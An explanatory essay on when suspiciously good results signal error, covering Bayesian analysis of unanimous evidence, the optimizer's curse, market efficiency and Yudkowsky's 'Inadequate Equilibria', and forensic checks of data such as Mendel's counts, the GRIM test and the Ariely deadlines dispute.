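# "Too Good to Be True": When to Doubt an Easy Gain or a Clean Result

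## Why good news can be a sign of error

The rule of thumb "too good to be true" means suspecting an error before believing in a gain that looks too easy or a result that looks too clean. There are two separate reasons for it. The first is competition. Somebody should already have taken a free lunch, meaning a gain that is worth much more than it takes to get and is apparently open to anyone. The second is hidden failure, an unnoticed fault in a test, dataset or procedure that produces favourable results whether or not the claim is true. A broken instrument can give better numbers than a working one, so very good numbers can be evidence that the instrument is broken.

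In an economists' joke about competition, one economist spots a $20 bill on the ground, and another says it can't be real because someone would have picked it up by now. *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the opening of a book on when to trust your own judgement over that of institutions, adds the usual follow-up that a bill on a quiet street is worth picking up, but one that has sat for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York is probably fake or glued down. Yudkowsky also asked twenty people whether they had ever found a $20 bill on the street, and five had.

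So real bills on the street are rare, but that alone doesn't make the one you see a fake. Fakes are rare too, and on an ordinary street they are probably much rarer. What matters is the ratio of fakes to real bills among those that look like this one and have lain there this long. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows this most plainly when written in odds:

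$$\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{not claim}\mid\text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{claim})}{P(\text{not claim})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{not claim})}$$

The first fraction on the right comes from the prior, the probability you give the claim before you see the new evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

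Suppose that, among bills found on floors, genuine ones outnumber fake or glued ones by a hundred to one. On a quiet street, a bill of either kind would probably still be there when you came by, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay near a hundred to one in favour of a real bill. At Grand Central, suppose a genuine bill has one chance in 100,000 of lying untouched for three hours, and a glued one has one chance in two. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 50,000, and the odds become 500 to 1 that the bill is fake or glued, even though it looks the same as the one on the quiet street. The same reasoning underlies doubts about easy profits in share trading.

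### When every test agrees

Hidden failure can occur even without many competitors. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how it affects repeated tests. Their first example is an imaginary Roman-era clay pot, dug up in Britain and equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each positive result therefore multiplies the odds of British origin by 0.7/0.3, and ten in a row would bring them to about 4,800 to 1.

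Now suppose that 1% of pots, half of them British and half Italian, come from workshops that added the trace element during manufacture. These contaminated pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. After *n* positive results and no negative ones, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{British})}{P(\text{Italian})} = \frac{0.99\times0.7^{n} + 0.01\times0.9^{n}}{0.99\times0.3^{n} + 0.01\times0.9^{n}}$$

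The probability of British origin peaks at about 95% after five positives, then falls to 90% after ten and 62% after twenty. It falls because 0.9 raised to a high power shrinks much more slowly than 0.7 does. An uncontaminated test should have given several negatives in twenty tries, so an unbroken run of positives increasingly suggests contamination, whose probability has by then risen from 1% to about 75%. On the same inputs, eight positives and two negatives make British origin more likely than ten straight positives do, at nearly 99% rather than 90%.

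As positive results accumulate, the probability that the pot is British falls back to the prior of 50%, but no lower, because contamination makes the tests uninformative without being evidence for Italy. Gunn and colleagues point out that if 80% of contaminated pots were British, the probability would settle at 80% instead.

They then applied the model to police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment with simulated crimes. Witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses picked somebody anyway. If those picks are spread evenly over six people, an innocent suspect has a 13.3% chance of being picked. For the remaining inputs, they assumed a 50% prior probability of guilt and a small share of biased line-ups, in which each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. In any one line-up, the bias affects every witness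 or none.

If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks when three witnesses agree, and it never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks with five witnesses, and it is lower when ten agree (97.7%) than when three do (98.3%).

In a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that the paper contains no data on real line-ups and suspected that the result relies heavily on an assumption of independence. The objection seems right about the bias, on which the result depends. The error rates do come from an experiment, but nobody measured how often line-ups are biased or whether the bias affects every witness. If it affected only some of them, unanimity would be much less suspicious. Courts shouldn't rely on the particular numbers, though the shape of the curve is solid.

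The same caution applies to the paper's most quoted illustration, a passage in the Talmud under which a defendant would go free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin condemned him. Gunn and colleagues read it as an early safeguard against systemic error. In their line-up model, the probability of guilt is barely above chance when 23 witnesses are unanimous. A commenter on Gelman's post replied that the passage is usually taken to mean that a case should stay open to new evidence. The Talmud's own reason, that judges should wait a day in the hope of finding points for the defence, fits the commenter's reading at least as well as it fits Gunn and colleagues'.

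### When the gain is too large

Good news can also come as a single big number instead of a count of agreeing tests. The simplest case has no hidden failure, only random noise. Suppose the true gains from a family of interventions average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and measurement adds noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. Half the variance in the measurements is then noise, so the best estimate of a true gain is half the measured one. That estimate is 1 for a measured gain of 2, and 3 for a measured gain of 6. Statisticians call this discount shrinkage.

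Anyone who picks the best-looking option without discounting its estimate will be disappointed on average, even if no single estimate is biased, because the winner tends to be an option whose error happened to be favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook illustration with three options, each truly worth zero, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of the three will look worth about 0.85. With thirty options, the figure is around 2.

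As the options become more different from each other, the one that looks best is more often the best, so the disappointment shrinks, but slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their own earlier paper, in which a faulty simulation had made the disappointment look too small. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first printed.

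They recommend combining each estimate with a prior before choosing. Often the same option still wins, but the chooser expects less of it. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave the example of ten boxes of coins. One holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are very noisy, and the highest reads 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

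So far, a bigger measurement has still been better news than a smaller one of the same precision. You discount a 6 more than a 4, but you still prefer the 6. That changes once some measurements are broken. Suppose the gains and noise are the same as before, but 1% of measurements come from a faulty gauge. Its readings are unrelated to the true gain and average zero, with a standard deviation of 10.

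| Measured gain | Expected true gain, gauge always works | Chance that the gauge is broken | Expected true gain, allowing for that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 91% | 0.3 |

A working gauge almost never shows a 6, which is more than four standard deviations from the mean, but a broken one often shows readings that large. Although only 1% of gauges are broken, they produce 90% of the readings of 6, so a measured gain of 6 is worse news than a measured gain of 2.

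Whether an extreme observation should be ignored depends on the tails of the noise, or how quickly errors become rare as they grow. Hayashi (2020), in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model*, credits the statistician Philip Dawid with the formal result, from 1973. If both the prior and the noise follow a normal bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observation, however far apart they are. If the noise has a heavy tail, meaning huge errors are less rare, an extreme observation drops out of the estimate.

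*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper about training language models on an imperfect reward score, proved a version of this for selection. In its setup, a score is the true value plus an independent error, and only cases that score above some threshold are kept. If the error's tail is heavy, and heavy enough compared with that of the true value, raising the threshold far enough brings the expected true value of the kept cases back to the average for all cases. If the error has a thin enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising with the threshold.

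Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated the same thing with companies. Half of the firms have high skill. A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck, which it draws once and keeps for life. In every period, the worst tenth of the 50 firms exit and new ones replace them. With normally distributed luck, the share of skilled firms rises and stays up. With heavy-tailed luck, it rises at first and then drifts back to nearly 50%, so firms that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20.

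Selection works in their model if firms draw new luck every period. The share of skilled firms then never fell back, even when luck came from the heavy-tailed distribution, because each period was a separate test. A firm that keeps one lucky draw instead passes the same test a hundred times. The pot has this same problem, since a twenty-first run of the same assay would repeat whatever was wrong with the first twenty. A different method of tracing where the clay came from might not.

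### What the argument needs

A good result is a reason for doubt only if a particular fault would be more likely to produce it than the truth would. A sceptic needs to identify such a fault, not just say that something might have gone wrong. Suppose contaminated pots tested positive only half the time. A run of positives would then be evidence against contamination, and ten in a row would raise the probability of British origin above 99.9%.

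A third example from Gunn and colleagues shows the borderline case. Cryptographic software often uses a randomised test to check that a number is prime. A prime always passes, and a composite number passes any one round at most a quarter of the time, so after *k* rounds the chance of wrongly accepting a composite should be at most 4 to the power −*k*. But a stray memory error could flip one bit in the program and make it accept everything. The researchers put the chance of that at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for code that stays in memory for a month, which is more than 2 to the power 80 times the error rate that designers aim for. Extra rounds can't push the risk below that level, but they don't lower confidence either, because a prime passes every round of a working test just as reliably as any number passes a broken one. More clean results lower confidence only when a properly working process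 should have produced some imperfect ones.

The failure also has to make the test uninformative. If contaminated pots still tested positive slightly more often when they were British, the probability of British origin would fall as contamination became likely, then rise again towards certainty as enough results from the weaker test accumulated.

Good news can also count against a claim even when nothing has malfunctioned. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, describe villagers who hunt for legendary animals in a forest and put their evidence in a museum. The museum has sharp photographs of some animals, nothing on others, perhaps because nobody looked, and many pictures of a few, all blurry. The animals with only blurry pictures are the least likely to exist, because plenty of people evidently looked for them and nobody got a clear photograph.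 By the Grand Central argument, if good evidence were available, somebody would already have found it, just as somebody would have picked up the bill.

In the paper's formal model, weak and strong studies both become more common as interest in a hypothesis grows, and outsiders see only the successes. A weak success is more likely if the hypothesis is true, but it also suggests high interest, which makes the absence of strong successes stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose weak studies succeed 20% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 5% when it is false, while strong studies succeed 90% and 1% of the time. On its own, a weak success would multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by four. But if you are unsure enough about the level of interest and see no strong successes, each further weak success lowers those odds. If a gamma distribution describes your uncertainty,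 this happens when its variance exceeds about 3.5 times its mean. (The paper prints 3.7 because it uses .4 where it should use .2.) If the variance is ten times the mean, and people attempt weak and strong studies equally often, each new weak success, such as a blurry photograph, cuts the odds roughly in half.

Unlike in the line-up, no study in this model is biased, and the probability can fall well below the prior instead of stopping there. The paradox depends on strong evidence being easy enough to get that someone would have looked for it. Chikina and Pegden warn against using the paradox to dismiss a finding just because better evidence is imaginable, since better evidence nearly always is. The paradox also requires failures to stay hidden; if every study's outcome becomes public, a weak success raises the odds again.

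## Why some easy gains are left untaken

A $20 bill won't lie for hours on the floor of Grand Central, because plenty of people pass it, want it, and can pick it up without permission. Trading in the shares of large companies meets these three conditions better than almost anything else. Economists therefore expect share prices to reflect what traders already know, a claim they call the efficient-market hypothesis.

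Many highly skilled people search for wrong prices. *Inadequacy and Modesty* describes an industry that offers people with physics doctorates millions of dollars and enormous computing clusters, and where they quickly learn whether they were right. Finding a 1% error in the market's estimate can be worth a billion dollars, and thousands of these people can act on what they find without asking anybody. When they buy an underpriced share, they push its price up, which removes the error. So if your uncle tripled his money last year and credits his skill, Yudkowsky guesses that the strategy carried hidden risks that happened not to materialise.

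A price is efficient if you can't predict its average future movement from what you know. You may still expect it to move. Suppose you think a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put. The expected change is $3 minus $3, or zero, so the price is efficient relative to what you know, although a company insider might be able to predict its movement better.

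Markets can't eliminate every easy gain, because searching for them costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, considered traders who can either pay for information about a share or simply watch its price. If the price already reflected all the information, nobody who paid for research would earn the money back, so everybody would stop. The price would then reflect none of it, and the first trader to resume research would make a large profit. In their model, the market settles between these extremes. Random variation in supply hides part of what the informed traders know, and more traders buy information until the gain from it just covers the cost. Some mispricing has to remain to pay for the search, so the profit from it is more like payment for work than an easy gain.

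McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how far such gains shrink once people know about them. They studied 97 variables that published studies had found to predict share returns. Compared with returns in the original data, trading on these variables earned 26% less between the end of each study's data and its publication, and 58% less after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the original finding was a statistical fluke, and attribute the further fall to investors who had learned of the research. Returns fell most for the variables that had originally earned the most. The remaining returns were higher in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where competitors have more trouble acting on what they know.

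### Mistakes that nobody can profit from

To correct a price that is too high, somebody has to be able to bet against it. Share traders do this by short-selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less. Nobody can do that with a particular house. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 fools who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 fund managers who expect a fall. The fools bid against each other until half of them give up. The fund managers can refuse to buy, but they can't make money from being right, so prices stay too high. They could profit from an underpriced house by buying it, so a town like this should have many overpriced houses and few bargains.

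Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable, meaning that you may see a mistake in it but can't profit from it. Fees can have the same effect as a ban on short-selling. At one point in the 2016 US presidential campaign, the betting site PredictIt put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60%, while the larger Betfair put it at 80%. In principle, you could have bet on Clinton at PredictIt for 60 cents and on Donald Trump at Betfair for 20 cents, and collected a dollar whichever of them won. But US residents couldn't legally use Betfair, and PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850. Yudkowsky expected to make little more than $30 after taxes by betting on Clinton at PredictIt. The gap persisted because these obstacles kept bettors from closing it.

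Most of society isn't a market in which people trade on errors, so the book adds a third term, adequacy. A part of society is adequate at a given rate if people there have already taken the obvious gains available at that rate. For example, medicine is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no well-known but unused method could do so. Otherwise it is inadequate at that rate.

The book's model of academic research shows how inadequacy can last even when everyone competes hard. Researchers want citations, so one of them will take on any clearly visible project that yields at least two citations per day of work. Suppose at first that funders want only to buy as many years of healthy life per dollar as they can. A project that offers 1,000 such years per dollar might still go undone because it would produce too few citations. But this situation is fragile, because a single researcher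 who cares more about lives than citations will do the project, and a second will take the next best, at perhaps 500 years per dollar.

Now suppose that funders want prestige instead. A project that would add 100 years of healthy life per dollar may still go undone, because it needs both a researcher who will accept few citations and a funder who will accept little prestige. The model's weak point is its assumption that the two won't find each other. Yudkowsky says that matching researchers with funders works far less well than matching buyers and sellers of shares, so the gap could last a long time, but an organised group of altruists that included both researchers and funders could close it.

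Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups:

- The people who make a decision may gain little from making it well.
- They may have no way to tell which of the people advising them is right, much as someone buying a used car can't tell an honest seller from a dishonest one.
- Everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that no one can improve by changing alone, which game theorists call a bad Nash equilibrium. Buyers use the classified-ads site Craigslist because the sellers are there, and the sellers stay because of the buyers, even if all of them would prefer a better site.

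All three reasons appear in the book's account of American infants who had to be fed through a vein. The standard formula got its fat from soybean oil. In one trial among infants with liver damage, 18 of the 49 on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 on fish oil. In 2016 doctors still needed special permission to use the fish-oil product, which the US regulator approved only in 2018. A researcher who ran a bigger trial would have earned little credit for confirming someone else's finding. Officials and the public heard the warning about soybean oil among hundreds of others, and a doctor who switched formulas without permission risked dismissal.

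The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, liked this analysis but doubted that it's needed so often. In about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he eventually found one person who could have solved the problem without burdening anyone but chose not to. That may understate the burden on the official, who might have to do fifteen minutes' extra work or explain an exception to a superior. But if Aaronson is right, some easy gains go untaken only because one person is stubborn, and a determined outsider might do better than the book suggests.

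Yudkowsky's advice to outsiders is mostly discouraging. He calls gains that someone in the system is able and motivated to take "free energy", and he expects competitors to have taken nearly all of these gains, even in fields that do their official job badly. Someone with a better treatment still has to compete for grants and journal space with people who have spent their careers learning to win them. An outsider who sees that a system fails at its stated purpose may still be unable to beat the people in it at what they are really competing for. He also warns that anyone who relaxes their self-doubt even slightly can find an argument that almost anything is inadequate.

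### The Bank of Japan

The book's first big example is the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky concluded from economics blogs, above all Scott Sumner's, that the bank was creating too little money and that this had cost the country trillions of dollars in growth. He couldn't profit from this because investors had reached the same view and share prices already reflected it. Only the bank could change the policy, and its governors earned no bonus for a stronger economy.

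*Book Review* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the book, illustrates the governors' incentives with made-up scores. A central banker gains 10 points from a boom under either policy. In a slump, the banker loses 10 points if money was loose but none if it was tight, because tight money is the respectable choice. Suppose tight money brings a boom 30% of the time, for an average of 3 points. Loose money must then bring a boom more than 65% of the time before the banker prefers it, so the banker would still choose tight money even if loose money were twice as likely to bring a boom.

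In 2013, under a new governor, the Bank of Japan set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that Japan's real GDP, its output adjusted for inflation, had been falling and then grew by 2.3%. Matthew Barnett later checked official data and found that real GDP had not been falling, apart from the slump after the 2008 financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation didn't settle at the bank's 2% target either. Prices jumped in April 2014, but almost certainly because of a sales tax increase.

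Sumner replied that the policy did help, though "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. Japanese share prices had moved as if investors expected growth to improve, and unemployment fell well below its mid-2000s level. The working-age population was also shrinking faster than before, so even steady growth could be a sign of success. Losing one percentage point of growth every year for a decade would cost Japan's economy, then worth about $5 trillion a year, nearly $3 trillion in total. But the losses would have to keep building up to reach that total, and Sumner holds that creating money has no effect on real output in the long run, which implies that they should eventually fade.

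Yudkowsky was probably right that the bank should have created more money, but the growth figures don't confirm that its policy had cost trillions. Because inflation stayed low, it's also unclear whether the bank ever went as far as he wanted. The incentives explain how a bad policy could survive, but they aren't evidence of how bad it was. Yudkowsky was an outsider who had picked a good expert to follow, yet he still seems to have misread what the results showed about the size of the loss.

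### 130 light bulbs

In the other main example, Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression. The standard treatment, sitting in front of a bright light box, hadn't helped, but spending time in the Chilean summer had. So he wondered whether she just needed more light. He searched for studies of the idea and found none.

He calls the argument that should have stopped him here "Chesterton's Absence of a Fence". The writer G. K. Chesterton advised people not to remove a fence until they knew why someone had put it there. The reverse argument is that you shouldn't build a fence where there is none, because if it were a good idea, somebody would already have built it. The argument has some force in this case. By the book's rough figures, about 3% of Americans, or some 9 million people, have severe winter depression that light boxes don't relieve. If a $1,000 lighting system could help them, a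 company should have been able to make a fortune selling it.

Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that anyone had looked, because he saw no large group competing to invent treatments for winter depression the way traders compete over share prices. A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* found some support for this in an article by researchers at the US drug regulator. The article reported that failure to find the right dose was a major reason for rejecting new drugs, and that late-stage trials seldom explore doses formally. If companies with a drug to sell neglect dosing, it's plausible that nobody had tried a much larger dose of light.

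Yudkowsky bought 130 LED bulbs for about $600 and hung half of them in the living room and half in his wife's bedroom. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter. They partly returned in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. He said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people.

Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues later ran a controlled trial, reported in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (2022). They randomly assigned patients either to spend at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home or to sit in front of a standard light box for 30 minutes a day. All 62 patients who started treatment were still in the study after four weeks. Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. Within the bright-room group, patients with brighter rooms improved more, but the researchers hadn't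 assigned brightness at random, so the difference could have other causes.

For the average patient, the bright room looks more convenient than the light box but no more effective, though a trial of this size could miss a moderate difference. The trial doesn't settle the case Yudkowsky described, where light boxes fail, because its light-box patients improved as a group. For people whom light boxes don't help, the evidence still comes from one patient over two winters.

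The trial does support his suspicion that the idea had gone untested, since Sandkühler and colleagues set out to get a first estimate of how well it might work. It also fits the academic model surprisingly well, because an unusual researcher and an unusual funder had found each other. In a post announcing the results, *Let’s give people with winter depression*, one of the researchers thanked the online rationalist and effective altruism communities for inspiring the study and helping the team find money for it. But the gain turned out to be smaller than the book's example suggested, so a missing study is only weak evidence of whether an idea is good or bad.

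### Should you defer to everyone else?

Modest epistemology is the view that you should rarely trust your own judgement over that of experts or the majority. The software developer Hal Finney argued for it in *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, saying that most people would hold more accurate beliefs if they adopted the most popular view on most questions, and that you have no special reason to think you're an exception. Finney would let you depart from the majority only for unusually good reasons. It isn't enough that your opinion seems sound to you, because people who disagree with you feel the same way about theirs.

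Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, recommends deferring to an idealised consensus of experts and giving your own impression hardly any weight. Lewis separates how a question looks to you from what you believe after taking everyone else's judgement into account, so someone can keep developing an unpopular theory while accepting that it's probably wrong.

Yudkowsky objects that people who defer by habit will do so whether or not the institution deserves it. He would rather spend most of his effort on the question itself, some on how reliable the authorities and his own reasoning are likely to be, and very little on ranking himself against other people. He adds that choosing between experts who disagree is much easier than outdoing them, just as picking the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race is easier than winning it. On Japan, for example, he followed Sumner rather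 than inventing his own theory of money.

His advice is more cautious than his tone. He expects a person to substantially improve on civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, each time after years of work. About once a year, someone might combine existing unorthodox ideas to solve a personal problem, as with the light bulbs. Only siding with one group of experts against another should be common.

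Alexander admired the book's account of why institutions fail but called its attack on modesty the biggest disappointment. Yudkowsky had said he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people accomplishing great things. Alexander answered that the purpose of modesty is to prevent disasters. He gave the example of his father, who used to come out of sales presentations for holiday time-shares convinced that he should buy one. He never did, because his family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it. The offer still looked good to him, but he accepted that such offers look good to nearly everyone who hears the pitch.

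Yudkowsky's defence is that people who read a book like his reason better than average, so they shouldn't move their opinions towards the average. Alexander thinks this is probably true, but compares it to a guide that urges everyone to buy lots of shares and comes in a package addressed only to Warren Buffett. A reader who wrongly believed they were Buffett would follow it as confidently as Buffett would. Aaronson is kinder about the book as a whole, but finds its last third weaker for a related reason. Yudkowsky recounts advice he gave people but leaves out the details of their situations, so readers can't tell whether the advice was any good.

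Yudkowsky's examples can't settle the dispute, because he chose them. He admits that the Japanese one is cherry-picked, and he also reports some misses, including his endorsement of a contrarian theory of obesity and a lost $25 bet that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson. Even a complete list of his recommendations that governments adopted would overstate his accuracy, since, as he notes, governments are most likely to try the policies that mainstream experts already favour. A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* gave a hypothetical example. If you propose 50 policies, governments adopt 10, and 8 of those work, your record looks excellent even if any expert could have told you that 30 of the other 40 were terrible.

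## How investigators read results that look too clean

An outsider who doubts an expert's result can sometimes check the numbers instead of arguing about whom to trust. Investigators look for three warning signs: an effect too large for its supposed cause, results that fit a theory more closely than chance allows, and numbers that real data couldn't produce. Judging whether an effect is too large requires knowing what effects are normal, but judging a close fit requires only probability theory, and spotting an impossible number requires only arithmetic.

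### Mendel's peas

The best-known case of data that fit a theory too closely comes from Gregor Mendel, the monk who founded genetics. He crossed pea plants and counted how many offspring showed each form of a trait. His theory often predicted a ratio of 3 to 1. Of 7,324 seeds, for example, 5,474 were round and 1,850 wrinkled, close to the predicted 5,493 and 1,831.

In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (Fisher, 1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher measured the gap between Mendel's counts and his theory with the chi-square statistic:

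$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

The chi-square statistic measures how far observed counts are from those a theory predicts. If the theory is true, the statistic averages 1 by chance for each independent comparison. For Mendel's round and wrinkled seeds, it is about 0.26. Researchers usually check whether the statistic is too high for the theory to be right, but Fisher checked whether Mendel's was too low, meaning that the counts matched the theory too closely. Mendel's experiments contain 84 independent comparisons, so the total should have been around 84, but it was 41.6. Fisher calculated that a total that low has a probability of about 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got about 2 in 100,000.

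Fisher also found counts that matched a wrong prediction. To learn whether a plant was a hybrid or pure-bred, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and checked whether any showed the recessive form. A hybrid has a 5.6% chance (0.75 to the tenth power) of producing ten offspring without the recessive form, in which case Mendel would have misclassified it as pure-bred. He expected 400 hybrids among 600 plants and reported 399, but these mistakes should have lowered his count to about 377. A later experiment with 473 plants showed a similar discrepancy, and Fisher put the chance of the total discrepancy at 1 in 444. Good luck is a poor explanation, because the counts agreed with what Mendel expected rather than with what his theory implies.

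Fisher considered innocent explanations. Someone sorting discoloured seeds might count doubtful ones in the theory's favour, but that wouldn't explain the results of experiments that classified whole plants. Mendel might have unconsciously picked larger plants, which could have been hybrids more often, but in the later experiment he must have tested every plant. Fisher concluded that most of the data "have been falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations", and suggested that an assistant might have deceived Mendel.

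Scholars published at least 50 papers on this accusation between 1964 and 2007. Pires and Branco accept Fisher's calculation but offer a model in which unconscious bias produces the close fit without fraud. For example, an experimenter might repeat a trial that had come out badly and keep the better result. Mendel did repeat one trial after getting 60 hybrids in 100 where he expected about 67. He got 65 the second time, but he reported both results.

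The dispute remains open because inventing data and selecting it in a biased way would both move the counts towards the expected ratio. Mendel's laws are correct either way, so a suspiciously close fit is evidence about how somebody handled the data, and much weaker evidence about whether the claim is true.

### Averages that can't exist

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduced a check that needs only an average and the number of people it was calculated from. In their made-up example, 28 people rate, in whole numbers from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, and the reported average is 5.19. That average is impossible because the 28 answers must add up to a whole number, and a total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 while a total of 146 gives 5.21.

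Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology papers and could apply the test to 71. Of those 71, 36 contained at least one average that seemed impossible. They requested the data behind the 21 papers with the more serious problems and got data or an explanation for nine. All nine contained real reporting errors, but the causes were mostly mundane, such as a misreported sample size, a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells, or a number copied incorrectly.

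The test can also go wrong if the investigator misunderstands how a score was calculated. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic assumed that each man had given one rating per smell and found several averages impossible. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those averages possible. In the Kool-Aid example, if each person's score were the average of three answers, there would be 84 answers, and a total of 436 would give the reported 5.19.

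### Two studies of deadlines

A 2026 dispute over a famous psychology paper drew on several kinds of evidence. Dan Ariely, now at Duke University, and Klaus Wertenbroch, of the business school INSEAD, reported in 2002 that people perform better with evenly spaced deadlines than with deadlines they set themselves or a single deadline at the end. Hyndman and Bisin (2026), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated one of the experiments and found that deadlines made a negligible difference.

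In 2006, Kyle Hyndman received the original data files from Ariely's email account. He later passed them to Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who run Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research.

*Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) begins with Study 2, the experiment that had failed to replicate. The study's 60 participants each corrected errors in three documents. The 20 with evenly spaced deadlines made 136 corrections on average, and the 20 with only a final deadline made 71. The two averages differed by 2.5 standard deviations, a measure of effect size called Cohen's d.

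The reported effect of deadlines on proofreading is larger than the difference in height between men and women, which has an effect size of about 1.8. The bloggers also compared it with an experiment in which some people read nine arguments, others read three, and everyone estimated how many they had read. The effect size there was 1.49. It's hard to believe that deadlines affect proofreading more than the number of arguments people read affects their estimate of that number.

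The individual records were stranger still. Of the 20 participants with only a final deadline, 18 had a "twin" who had made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three documents. The twins' ID numbers were always ten apart, and there were no twins in the other two groups. Measures that should rise and fall together were also almost unrelated, although they were strongly correlated in the replication:

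| Measure | Original data | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations among five ratings of the task, such as liking and interest | −0.29 to 0.18 | 0.63 to 0.92 |
| Correlations between corrections on different documents | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Correlations between minutes reported for different documents | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Share of time estimates that were round numbers | 11.7% | 85% |

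People who estimate how long a task took usually say 20 or 30 minutes, not 17 or 32. If only 11.7% of the reported times are round numbers, that is close to the 10% expected by chance alone.

These signs aren't all independent, because the missing correlations helped inflate the effect size. When people who do well on one document also do well on the others, total scores vary more, so the same gap between the groups gives a smaller effect size. With correlations like the replication's and the same variation on each document, that gap would have had an effect size of about 1.8.

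When Ariely refused in 2024 to let the replicators publish a summary of their own analysis of the data, he raised the possibility that Hyndman had the wrong file. That would have been an innocent explanation, but the file reproduces all nine averages and all nine standard errors in the paper's main figure. Accidents such as pasting a block of rows twice or scrambling some columns might each explain some of the other oddities, but neither would remove the round numbers from people's time estimates. Uri and colleagues couldn't think of an innocent explanation for everything, and concluded that somebody had severely tampered with the data or made them up.

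#### Thirteen grades

Study 1 compared two sections of an MIT course. One had evenly spaced deadlines for three papers, and students in the other chose their own. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026), the bloggers tried to work out how five component grades determined the final grades. Across both sections combined, the components explained only 56.5% of the variation in final grades. The bloggers considered several harmless reasons: the instructor might have used discretion, the formula might have been more complicated than they assumed, the file might have become scrambled, or the two sections might have used different rules.

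The investigators analysed the two class sections separately. In the section with evenly spaced deadlines, every final grade was the simple average of the five components, with everyone getting full marks for participation. In the other section, where students chose their own deadlines, the same rule gave the recorded grade for 36 of the 49 students. The other 13 grades differed from the calculated average by whole numbers, such as 10 points up or 20 down, and 12 of the 13 differences favoured the paper's claim that students who chose to spread out their deadlines did better. The section's average was 85.76 with or without the changes.

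The bloggers then found a draft of the paper from 2001, which didn't include that claim. It gave the same average for the section but a different t statistic, a measure of how large the difference between two averages is compared with the noise. The published paper had *t*(97) = 3.03, and the draft had *t*(95) = 2.92. The grades in the spreadsheet give the published figure. When the bloggers undid the 13 changes, they got the draft's figure exactly. (The number in brackets also matches, because two students lacked some component grades and dropped out of the calculation.)

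This shows that the changes were made after the first submission. Wertenbroch then found the journal's old review letters and sent them to the bloggers. A reviewer had asked for evidence that students who chose deadlines similar to the imposed ones did about as well as students who had them imposed. The 13 changes made that analysis possible.

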